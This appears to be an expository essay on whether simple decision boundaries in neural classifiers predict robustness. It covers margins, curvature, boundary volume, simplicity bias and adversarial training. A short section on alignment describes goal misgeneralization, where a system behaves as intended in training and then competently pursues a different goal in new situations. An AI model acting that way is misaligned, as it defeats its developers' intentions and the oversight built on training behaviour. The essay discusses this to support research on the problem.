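# Do geometrically simple decision boundaries predict robustness under distribution shift?

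## The question and the ideas it rests on

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "aeroplane" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a slice of tissue. It divides all possible inputs into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is its decision boundary. Some boundaries are flat or gently curved, while others fold and twist around individual training examples. A simple boundary may suggest that the classifier learned a general pattern, and a contorted one that it memorized accidents of the training data. If so, a classifier with a simple boundary should also be more robust, meaning that its accuracy should hold up when its inputs change. Inputs may change because an attacker alters them or because they come from somewhere the training data did not cover. Researchers call a difference between the training data and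 the data a model is later used on a distribution shift.

The trouble is that "simple" and "robust" each have several meanings, and evidence about one pairing may say little about another.

### Scores, boundary and margin

A neural network classifier computes one score per class for an input $x$, written $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score. If $x$ is a photograph, it is a long list of pixel values, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per value. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where their scores tie:

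$$f_i(x) = f_j(x)$$

The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. With three or more classes, two classes can also tie where a third outscores both, but moving an input across such a tie doesn't change the prediction.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. If the margin is $\gamma$, no change to the input shorter than $\gamma$ can flip the predicted label. The margin depends on how distance is measured. Common choices are the straight-line length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) and the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

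For a deep network nobody can compute this distance exactly, so Elsayed and colleagues estimate it. They take the gap between the two scores, $f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, and pretend that near $x$ it changes at a constant rate in each direction, as a linear function would. The gradient of the gap gives the direction in which it changes fastest, and the gradient's length gives the rate. The quickest way to a tie is then to move straight along that direction until the gap is used up, which takes a distance of

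$$\frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert}$$

If the winning class leads by 3 points and its lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of movement, the estimated margin is half a unit. (The length in the denominator uses the same $\ell_2$ ruler if distances do; with $\ell_\infty$ distances it becomes the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.)

The estimate is exact when the scores are linear and becomes less accurate as they curve. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared it with distances found by searching directly for the closest boundary points, using a 12-layer network that classified images as ships or planes. For images very near the boundary, the formula gave about half the true distance, and for some images farther away it underestimated the distance by a factor of 20 or more. Moving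 along the gradient direction until the label changed worked much better, giving on average 1.06 times the true distance, though for 7% of the data this path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. This was one small network with an unusual design, so the exact factors may not apply to other networks, but the errors are a reason to check how any study that reports margins obtained them.

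Some papers, including *Neural Expansion* (2026), use "margin" to mean the score gap. Multiplying every score by ten makes that gap ten times larger but doesn't change the boundary or any point's distance to it. From here on, "margin" means the distance to the boundary.

A decision boundary can lie close to the data or far from it, whether it is flat or strongly curved. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry of adversarial examples, point out that how easily one can fool a classifier on a given input depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. So an argument that simpler boundaries resist attack must also explain why they would lie farther from the data.

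### Four things called robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that in many papers "robustness" refers only to resistance to attack. The word is used for at least four properties.

**Adversarial robustness** is resistance to small input changes chosen to cause an error. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet classified correctly. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in the harmful direction. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks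 and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give two measures of this property: accuracy under the worst possible change of size at most $\epsilon$, and the average distance from the data to the boundary. Both depend on margins, since no change of size up to $\epsilon$ can cause a correctly classified input to be misclassified if its margin exceeds $\epsilon$. Adversarial robustness is therefore tied to the boundary by definition, unlike the other three properties.

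**Corruption robustness** is resistance to damage that wasn't designed to fool the network, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. To build the test set ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of damage, each at five levels of severity, to labelled photographs from the large collection ImageNet. One type is Gaussian noise, the grain that appears in pictures taken in poor light. Corruption robustness concerns average performance over the corruptions, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. The two can differ greatly because random noise pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so much of its effect cancels out, whereas an attacker pushes all the pixels in the harmful direction.

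**Robustness to a new data source** is a separate property. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training set holds 302,436 patches from three hospitals, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), and the shifted test set holds 85,054 from a different hospital. Accuracy on data from an unseen source is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

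The new hospital's slides show different tissue and are not altered copies of the old ones. There is therefore no original image from which to measure a perturbation, and a network's margins on the training patches do not directly apply to the new slides. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift synthetic if researchers produce it by modifying existing images, and natural if it arises from real variation between datasets.

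**Robustness to the loss of a spurious correlation** concerns features that are correlated with the label in training but not later. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

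A rule that classifies images by background alone is right on 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images, and it is wrong on every waterbird on land. Average accuracy on data like the training set would not show this, so Sagawa and colleagues also report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits an input into core features, whose distribution given the label stays the same after the shift, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. In Waterbirds, every combination of bird type and background in the test set also occurs in training, and only the proportions change. In Camelyon17, the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. These distinctions matter because, as Koh and colleagues warn,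 robustness to one shift need not transfer to another.

### How training picks one function among many

Training data never single out one classifier, so choosing one requires something besides the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of mangoes at a market, each described by its colour and its softness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier marks some part of the square as "good". Suppose a straight line separates the good mangoes bought so far from the bad ones. Infinitely many wiggly curves also separate them, but these curves classify mangoes that nobody has tasted yet in different ways.

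One option is to forbid the alternatives and consider only straight lines. Another is to allow everything but make some functions more expensive than others. A regularizer does the latter. It is a term in the training objective that charges for some property of the function, so that training minimizes the error on the data plus the charge. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a neat case. Take a polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ with many terms and minimize

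$$\text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on the term $x$ and 1,024 on the term $x^{10}$. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit every point, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so training favors it. If the data follow a curve, the higher-order terms reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty.

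A prior expresses the same sort of preference through probability, by specifying how plausible each function is before any data come in. Penalties and priors are often interchangeable. Wilson's penalty, for instance, amounts to assuming that each coefficient comes from a bell curve centred on zero that gets narrower as $j$ rises.

A preference can also arise without anyone putting it there. For example, a model that predicts $w_1 a + w_2 b$ can perfectly fit a single training example with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and a target of 5 using many pairs of weights, including $(5, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights here only in proportion to the inputs $(1, 2)$. Starting from zero, it must therefore end at $(1, 2)$, which is also the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. On a new input with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the first pair predicts 5 and the second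 predicts 1. Which prediction is right depends on the world, not on the training method. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes this point about such preferences in general.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish this tie-breaking from regularization, which gives up some fit to the data for simplicity. The difference will matter for experiments, since adding a regularizer may change both how well a network fits its training data and which of the fitting functions it learns. Neural networks are widely thought to break ties in favour of simple functions even without a regularizer. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes this simplicity bias as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex and potentially more robust ones are equally compatible with the data.

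The theoretical case for preferring simplicity is respectable, but it does not cover distribution shift. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends trading fit for simplicity because doing so guarantees that error on the training data will probably be close to error on new data. This guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and Sterkenburg names distribution shift as a threat to it, so a link between simplicity and robustness under shift needs its own evidence.

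### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that, among trained networks, those with simpler boundaries tend to be more robust. One can test this by measuring both properties on many networks. A correlation would not explain why the two go together. For example, a larger and more varied training set might produce both smoother boundaries and better accuracy under shift, without either causing the other.

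A causal version of the claim is that making a network's decision boundary simpler, with everything else held fixed, makes the network more robust. Testing this requires an intervention, such as training the same network with and without a penalty on curvature. Holding everything else fixed is hard because most penalties change several properties at once.

The most ambitious of the three claims is that knowing a network is simple lets a person predict how it will behave after a shift. This is not quite a claim about robustness. A Waterbirds classifier that relies only on the background fails badly at test time, yet anyone who knows its rule can predict each of its mistakes. But knowing only that a classifier is simple does not help much if "go by the background" and "go by the bird" are both simple rules. One would also need to know which simple rule the classifier had learned.

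Combining this with the four kinds of robustness gives twelve different claims, before counting different definitions of "simple". A correlation between flat boundaries and resistance to attack would support one of them. It would be very weak evidence that flattening the boundary of a hospital's tumour classifier would help with another hospital's slides.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

A network's concept can match the human one on ordinary inputs but differ from it on others. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but fail on inputs that are very unlikely under the data distribution. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It warns that developers may believe they have taught a machine to recognize birds when it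 has actually learned a strange set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

This hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it matters more when a system uses a learned function to guide a search. Suppose a function rates plans and wrongly gives a top rating to one bad plan in a million. Someone who tries a hundred plans will probably never see such an error. A search through a billion plans will find about a thousand, and because it keeps the highest-rated plan, it may well end with one of them. It would be very useful to know whether simpler boundaries leave fewer of these errors. The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether ordinary training can eliminate them at all.

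The same concern applies to goals as well as concepts. A system might behave as intended throughout training and then competently pursue a different goal in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. If training is known to favor simple functions, developers might be able to work out beforehand which goal it has produced. But a goal is not a surface in the space of inputs, as a decision boundary is, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a situation is from one where the agent's goal and the intended goal would lead to different behavior.

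## What counts as a simple decision boundary

In the market mango example, each mango is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Three boundaries might separate the good mangoes from the bad: a horizontal line across the middle of the square, a circle of radius 0.25 around its centre, and a zigzag that crosses the middle from left to right in 20 equal segments, alternately climbing and falling at 45 degrees. Nearly everyone would agree that the line is the simplest. Whether the circle or the zigzag comes next depends on the measure of simplicity, and researchers have used at least half a dozen.

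### Curvature

A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so this one has curvature 4, while a straight line has curvature 0. In more dimensions, a boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a boundary in that space has 3,071 dimensions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the bending at each point with the shape operator, a matrix that gives the rate at which the perpendicular to the boundary turns as one moves along the boundary. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the principal curvatures, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions. They include the largest and smallest curvature at that point.

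The calculation starts from the gap between two scores, $F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, which is zero on the boundary. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, the curvature along the boundary in a direction $u$ of length 1 has size

$$\frac{|u^\top H u|}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert}$$

With the circle centred at the origin, we can take $F = x^2 + y^2 - 0.25^2$. The numerator is 2 and the gradient has length 0.5, which gives the correct curvature of 4. Doubling $F$ doubles both the numerator and the gradient length, so the curvature doesn't change. Paiton and colleagues list the formulas used in earlier papers. One omits the division by the gradient length, so its value changes when the scores grow, even if the boundary doesn't move. Another uses the second derivatives of the training loss instead of those of $F$. Two papers that both report curvature may therefore have measured different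 quantities.

Mean curvature can also mislead, because positive and negative curvatures cancel. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive in directions where the boundary bends towards the input and negative where it bends away. A saddle with curvatures 4 and −4 has a mean curvature of 0 but is far from flat. They found both signs at every boundary point they examined.

The zigzag has zero curvature everywhere except at its 19 corners, where curvature is undefined. Anyone who measured curvature at random points would almost certainly conclude that the zigzag was as simple as the line.

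Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use a definition of curvature that does account for corners. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it, do the same for the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. For the circle, that is the radius of the disc inside it, so the curvature is again 4. No ball, however small, fits into the tip of a zigzag corner, so the radius there is 0 and the curvature is infinite. The curvature is also high when parts of the boundary lie close together. Two parallel lines 0.02 apart have principal curvatures of 0, but the largest ball that fits between them has a radius of 0.01, so their curvature under this definition is 100.

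The drawback is that a single point sets the value for the whole boundary, so one sharp corner in a region without data counts as much as a thousand among the training examples. Fawzi and colleagues also considered the value too hard to estimate for image networks, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space instead. Each slice contained the shortest path from an image to the boundary, plus one random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight, except where several classes met. But Paiton and colleagues later measured notably larger curvatures among the directions in which the boundary is closest than among random ones, so the slices may have made the boundaries look flatter than they are.

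### Networks with piecewise flat boundaries

Curvature has a more basic problem with many networks in common use. Their units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network's class scores are linear functions of the input (plus a constant), and the boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary can change direction only where a unit switches, so it consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

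The principal curvatures of a ReLU network's decision boundary are 0 on every flat piece and undefined at the creases. The inscribed-ball curvature is infinite if the boundary has even one slight crease. Taken literally, neither definition can distinguish a barely bent ReLU boundary from a heavily creased one.

To study curvature, Fawzi and colleagues assume a smooth boundary in their theory, while Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU and trained their networks from scratch. ELU is a similar function that follows a smooth curve for negative inputs, though its second derivative jumps at zero. Paiton and colleagues report that the replacement had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. Their curvature measurements are for ELU networks, and they leave a large-scale analysis of ReLU networks to future work.

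Another way is to approximate second derivatives by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Paiton and colleagues attribute this method to Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-workers. The result depends on the distance between the points, so a curvature figure for a ReLU network means little without this step size. Suppose a ReLU network approximates the circle with a polygon of 100 equal sides, each about 0.016 long. Over a step of 0.001, the boundary usually doesn't turn at all, so most estimates are 0 and a few, at corners, are very large. Over a step of 0.1, it turns by about 0.4 radians, which gives the circle's curvature of 4.

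Another measure is the number of flat pieces in the boundary. The line has 1 and the zigzag has 20. No finite number of flat pieces forms an exact circle, but a 12-sided polygon stays within 0.01 of the circle here, so a ReLU network could approximate it with fewer pieces than the zigzag has. A stricter tolerance raises the count, although the shape hardly changes. The count also doesn't reflect the angles at which the pieces meet, so a nearly straight line made of 20 pieces that each turn by a hundredth of a degree gets the same count as the zigzag.

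### Surface volume

A boundary also has a size, which is a length in the square and an area in three dimensions. Mathematicians call this size "volume" in any number of dimensions. The line has length 1, the zigzag $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), and the circle about 1.57.

Nobody can measure this surface directly in thousands of dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate it from a thin tube that contains every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. For a smooth boundary, a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of the tube as

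$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon\left(k_0 + \frac{k_2\,\varepsilon^2}{3} + \dots\right)$$

where $k_0$ is the volume of the boundary itself and the later terms depend on its curvature. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the later terms hardly matter. To measure the circle, one could scatter random points over the square and count how many land within 0.01 of it. About 3.14% do, and dividing 0.0314 by 0.02 gives back the length of 1.57.

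The number of random points needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the dimension, so the method is practical for images. To decide whether a point is within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, Burfitt and colleagues run a one-step gradient attack and check whether the label changes. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound. Their networks use ReLU, which produces boundaries made of flat pieces. An exact tube formula is harder to obtain for these boundaries, so they treat the flat pieces as an approximation to a smooth surface.

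A boundary can have a large volume and yet behave almost exactly like a simple one. A zigzag with 2,000 segments instead of 20 still has length 1.41, but it is never more than 0.00025 from the straight line, so it would give nearly every mango the same label as the line.

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, use a rougher method. They find points on the boundary by moving in a straight line from an example of one class to an example of another, then calculate how evenly these points spread in different directions. Their score is an entropy that runs from 0, if all the points lie on one line, to 1, if they spread equally in every direction. The 20-segment zigzag scores about 0.03 and the circle scores 1. But Guan and Loew point out that a circle with a jagged edge also scores close to 1, so they recommend computing the score on small sections of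 the boundary.

### Total variation and image frequencies

Some measures describe how the network's output changes across the input space, and not just where the boundary runs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, take two training examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, blend one gradually into the other, and add up every rise and fall in the output along the way. The average over many pairs is the total variation:

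$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx$$

An output that climbs from 0 to 1 and then drops to 0.4 has a total variation of 1.6.

If the output is 1 for good mangoes and 0 for bad ones, total variation along a path is the number of times the label changes. Suppose the paths are vertical, run the full height of the square, and are spread evenly from left to right. Each path crosses the line and the zigzag once. Half miss the circle and half cross it twice, so the average is 1 for all three boundaries. Horizontal paths give an average of 0 for the line and 1 for both the circle and the zigzag. The result therefore depends on where the training examples lie. If they formed one tight cluster near the top of the square and another near the bottom, the zigzag would have the same total variation as the line.

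In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object that a function can have high total variation because it is steep rather than complicated. Between 0 and 1, the function $10x$ has a total variation of 10, while a full sine wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$, has a total variation of 4. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would multiply its total variation by ten without moving the boundary. Teney and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, having found networks with equal total variation but different accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

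As an alternative, Chang and colleagues use the fact that one can split an image into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. They blend only one band of frequencies from one image into another, leave the rest of the image intact, and measure how much the output varies per unit of change. The low band covers the bottom 25% of the frequency range and the high band the top 20%. Their measure is the ratio

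$$\frac{\text{sensitivity to low frequencies}}{\text{sensitivity to high frequencies}}$$

and they count a network with a higher ratio as simpler. Making all the scores ten times larger has no effect on it.

Chang and colleagues tested the ratio on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text, after replacing the ReLU units with progressively smoother ones and fine-tuning the models. In the ResNet-50 version, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while a measure based on total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In the larger ResNet-101, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with one dip. They conclude that their ratio is more informative. That follows only if smoother units make a network simpler in the relevant sense, which is partly what a measure of simplicity is meant to test.

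The ratio doesn't apply to the mango example, because the two numbers describing each mango have no spatial frequencies. The ratio and curvature can also give opposite results. A linear classifier that responds only to a fine checkerboard pattern of pixels has a flat boundary, but its sensitivity to low frequencies is 0, so it is as complex as possible by this measure.

For the three boundaries in the square, the other measures compare as follows.

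| Measure | Line | Circle | Zigzag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal curvature, away from corners | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inscribed-ball curvature | 0 | 4 | infinite |
| Number of straight pieces | 1 | infinite | 20 |
| Length | 1 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Entropy of boundary points | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Average label changes, vertical paths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average label changes, horizontal paths | 0 | 1 | 1 |

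Every measure ranks the line as simplest or tied for simplest, but their rankings of the circle and the zigzag differ. The circle is the most complex by length and the zigzag is the most complex by inscribed balls, while by principal curvature the zigzag ties with the line. So a finding that networks are more robust when they are "simpler" by one measure doesn't carry over to another measure without further evidence. The same goes for quantities that don't describe the boundary's shape, such as boundary thickness (the distance between two levels of the network's output), description length (the bits needed to state a model and its errors) and weight-space sharpness (how fast the training loss rises when the weights change).

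### Boundary volume and test accuracy

Burfitt and colleagues used their tube method to check whether networks with smaller boundaries are more accurate. They trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Some networks were convolutional, applying the same small filters all over an image, and others were fully connected, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. They varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5. Dropout is a regularizer that disables randomly chosen units at each training step. They trained ten networks from different random starts at each setting.

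They measured volume in two places, using 100,000 random points for each. Near training images, they sampled points in small cubes around those images. Between classes, they sampled points in cubes around places where the label changes on the way from one training image to another of a different class. They also tried sampling the entire input space, but those results were too noisy to use. The table shows what happened as dropout increased (SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms, and the models for the last two datasets were trained with Adam).

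| Network and data | Dropout with best test accuracy | Volume near training images | Volume between classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | highest rate | falls throughout | rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | about 0.4 | lowest at 0.3 | mostly rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | lowest around 0.3 | rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | levels off from 0.3 | lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | rises slightly, noisy |
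| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | falls |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | rises |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | where between-class volume peaks | falls throughout | rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | rises and falls repeatedly | dips at the same three rates |

In Burfitt and colleagues' convolutional results, boundary volume near the training images was smallest at or slightly before the dropout rate with the best accuracy. Between the classes, it mostly grew as accuracy improved. These results support a weaker claim than their summary, which calls boundary volume inversely proportional to accuracy. The growth between the classes is the opposite of what that summary suggests.

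Even the volume near the training images is ambiguous. It shrinks when the boundary becomes less folded, but also when the boundary moves away from the images and out of the cubes. The second change increases the margin without making the boundary simpler, and we can't tell from the experiment which change occurred.

The fully connected networks showed no single pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the most accurate ones had the largest volume between classes. Burfitt and colleagues observe that accuracy always peaked near a turning point in one of the two volumes, but such a match isn't very surprising when there are two curves to choose from and some are noisy. In six of the eight experiments, they also trained for longer at higher dropout rates, so dropout wasn't the only thing that changed. They present the experiments as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

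Guan and Loew had found a similar association with their entropy score. Of two networks trained on breast cancer records, the one with 97.0% test accuracy had a mean score of 0.087 and the one with 92.1% had 0.113. Among three networks that told cats from dogs, the most accurate also had the lowest score. But these were only five networks, and they differed in architecture as well as in their boundaries.

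Both studies used unmodified test images from the same collections as the training images, so neither involved a distribution shift. They offer some evidence, stronger for convolutional networks, that certain kinds of boundary simplicity are associated with ordinary test accuracy.

### Whether theory favours simple boundaries

Classical statistical theory gives some support to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, through the guarantee mentioned earlier that training error will probably be close to error on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this guarantee depends on the simplicity of the model class, the whole set of classifiers that training can choose from, rather than of the classifier it chooses. A class is simple in this sense if it has low capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there is enough training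 data, the guarantee holds for every classifier in the class at once.

The shapes of the individual boundaries don't affect this. Suppose someone draws 100 contorted boundaries before seeing any mangoes, then picks the one that best fits 2,000 tasted mangoes. By a standard bound, calculated from the number of boundaries and the number of mangoes, the probability is over 99% that all 100 have a training error within 5 percentage points of their true error. Conversely, a class of simple curves can have infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the class of all sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has infinite capacity even though each curve has a short formula with a single adjustable number.

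Modern networks aren't limited to a simple class of functions. Standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, but they still generalize well when trained on real labels. Many researchers attribute this to simplicity bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization, as the classical theory does for the simplicity of a class. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

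They add that the simplicity of an individual function depends on the language in which one describes it. Geometric measures of simplicity, such as a boundary's curvature, length and number of pieces, similarly depend on how one encodes the inputs. Suppose the boundary between good and bad mangoes is the straight line on which softness equals colour. If the seller had recorded the square of the colour value instead, the same boundary would be a curve, although every mango would keep its label.

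Simple boundaries may still generalize well without a theorem to prove it, and experiments could establish that they do. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the strongest candidates they found for such a theorem and don't claim to have checked every result. These candidates are bounds that apply to an individual network if it can be compressed into a short description. Some give useful numbers for real networks, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in a language fixed beforehand. The researchers who derived the bounds justify this assumption by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. The assumption is plausible for photographs, but it could hold for one source of images and fail for another.

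## Boundary curvature and adversarial attacks

Consider a classifier for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results plus a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The decision boundary, where the total is zero, is flat.

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2, and the picture reaches the boundary. Few people would notice, since 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about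 0.02, a hundredth of what is needed.

A boundary can be perfectly flat and still be easy to attack. The weight vector here has length 1, so this picture is a straight-line distance of 2 from the boundary, but an equally flat boundary could lie at any other distance. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al.) attributes adversarial examples to this kind of linear behaviour, in which many tiny effects add up. Later researchers found that robust networks are more linear near their data. The two claims are compatible because a linear function can have a steep or gentle slope.

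### Random noise and worst-case changes

Fawzi and colleagues worked out how random noise and adversarial attacks are related. They considered an attacker who can change an input only along combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. This is random noise of adjustable strength when $m = 1$ and an ordinary attack when $m$ equals the number of input dimensions, $d$.

For a flat boundary the calculation is short. If the score is $s$ and the weights form a vector $w$, the margin is $s / \lVert w \rVert$. An attacker who may move only within the random subspace can use only the part of $w$ that lies in it, written $P w$, so the distance to the boundary becomes $s / \lVert P w \rVert$. To see how long $Pw$ is, take $w$ to have length 1. Its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, and a random choice of directions favours none of them, so $m$ of them add up to $m/d$ on average. The length of $Pw$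 is therefore about $\sqrt{m/d}$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{distance within the subspace}}{\text{margin}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

For the cat picture, the factor is about 100 for a single random direction and 10 for 100 directions. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest possible one. For $m = 1$ the factor varies a lot between random directions, but for $m$ of 250 or more it is usually within about 15% of the formula's value.

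Curvature matters because the attacker now travels much farther than the margin. Over a sideways distance $L$, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ deviates from a flat one by about $\kappa L^2/2$. If the margin is $r$, then $L$ is about $r\sqrt{d/m}$, so the deviation is about $\kappa r d/(2m)$ times the margin. The combination $\kappa r d/m$ also appears in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries, which uses their inscribed-ball curvature. As long as $\kappa r$ is below about $0.2\,m/d$, the flat-boundary bounds still hold to within a factor of 0.875 on the low side and 1.45 on the high side. This condition is demanding, since when $m$ is 1% of $d$, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 500 times the margin.

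Even so, the square-root rule predicted distances well on real networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. The average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. They inferred that the boundaries had low curvature, which is plausible, but the theorem only shows that low-curvature boundaries follow the rule, and boundaries with other shapes might follow it too.

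The rule fixes the ratio between two distances but not the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in their review that only very strong random noise fools most networks, although a tiny adversarial change is enough for nearly every image. A flat boundary close to the image produces this combination. If the boundary wrapped tightly around the image, it would be close in almost every direction, and random noise would fool the network nearly as easily as an attack. Low curvature by itself is therefore a reason to expect that a network will tolerate random noise, but not that it will resist attacks.

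### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training minimizes a loss $\ell(x)$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training, the standard defence, minimizes the worst loss within a permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training approximates it by attacking the network as it learns. For each batch, the algorithm starts with a small random change to each image. It then calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds $\epsilon$, and repeats. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels. For CIFAR-10,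 the usual $\epsilon$ is 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Each attack step used in training requires another gradient calculation, so using fewer steps saves computation. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compares versions of the same network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. All five versions classified 84 to 88% of unmodified images correctly. Under a very strong attack, the versions trained with four or more steps still classified 46% correctly, while those trained with one or two steps classified none correctly.

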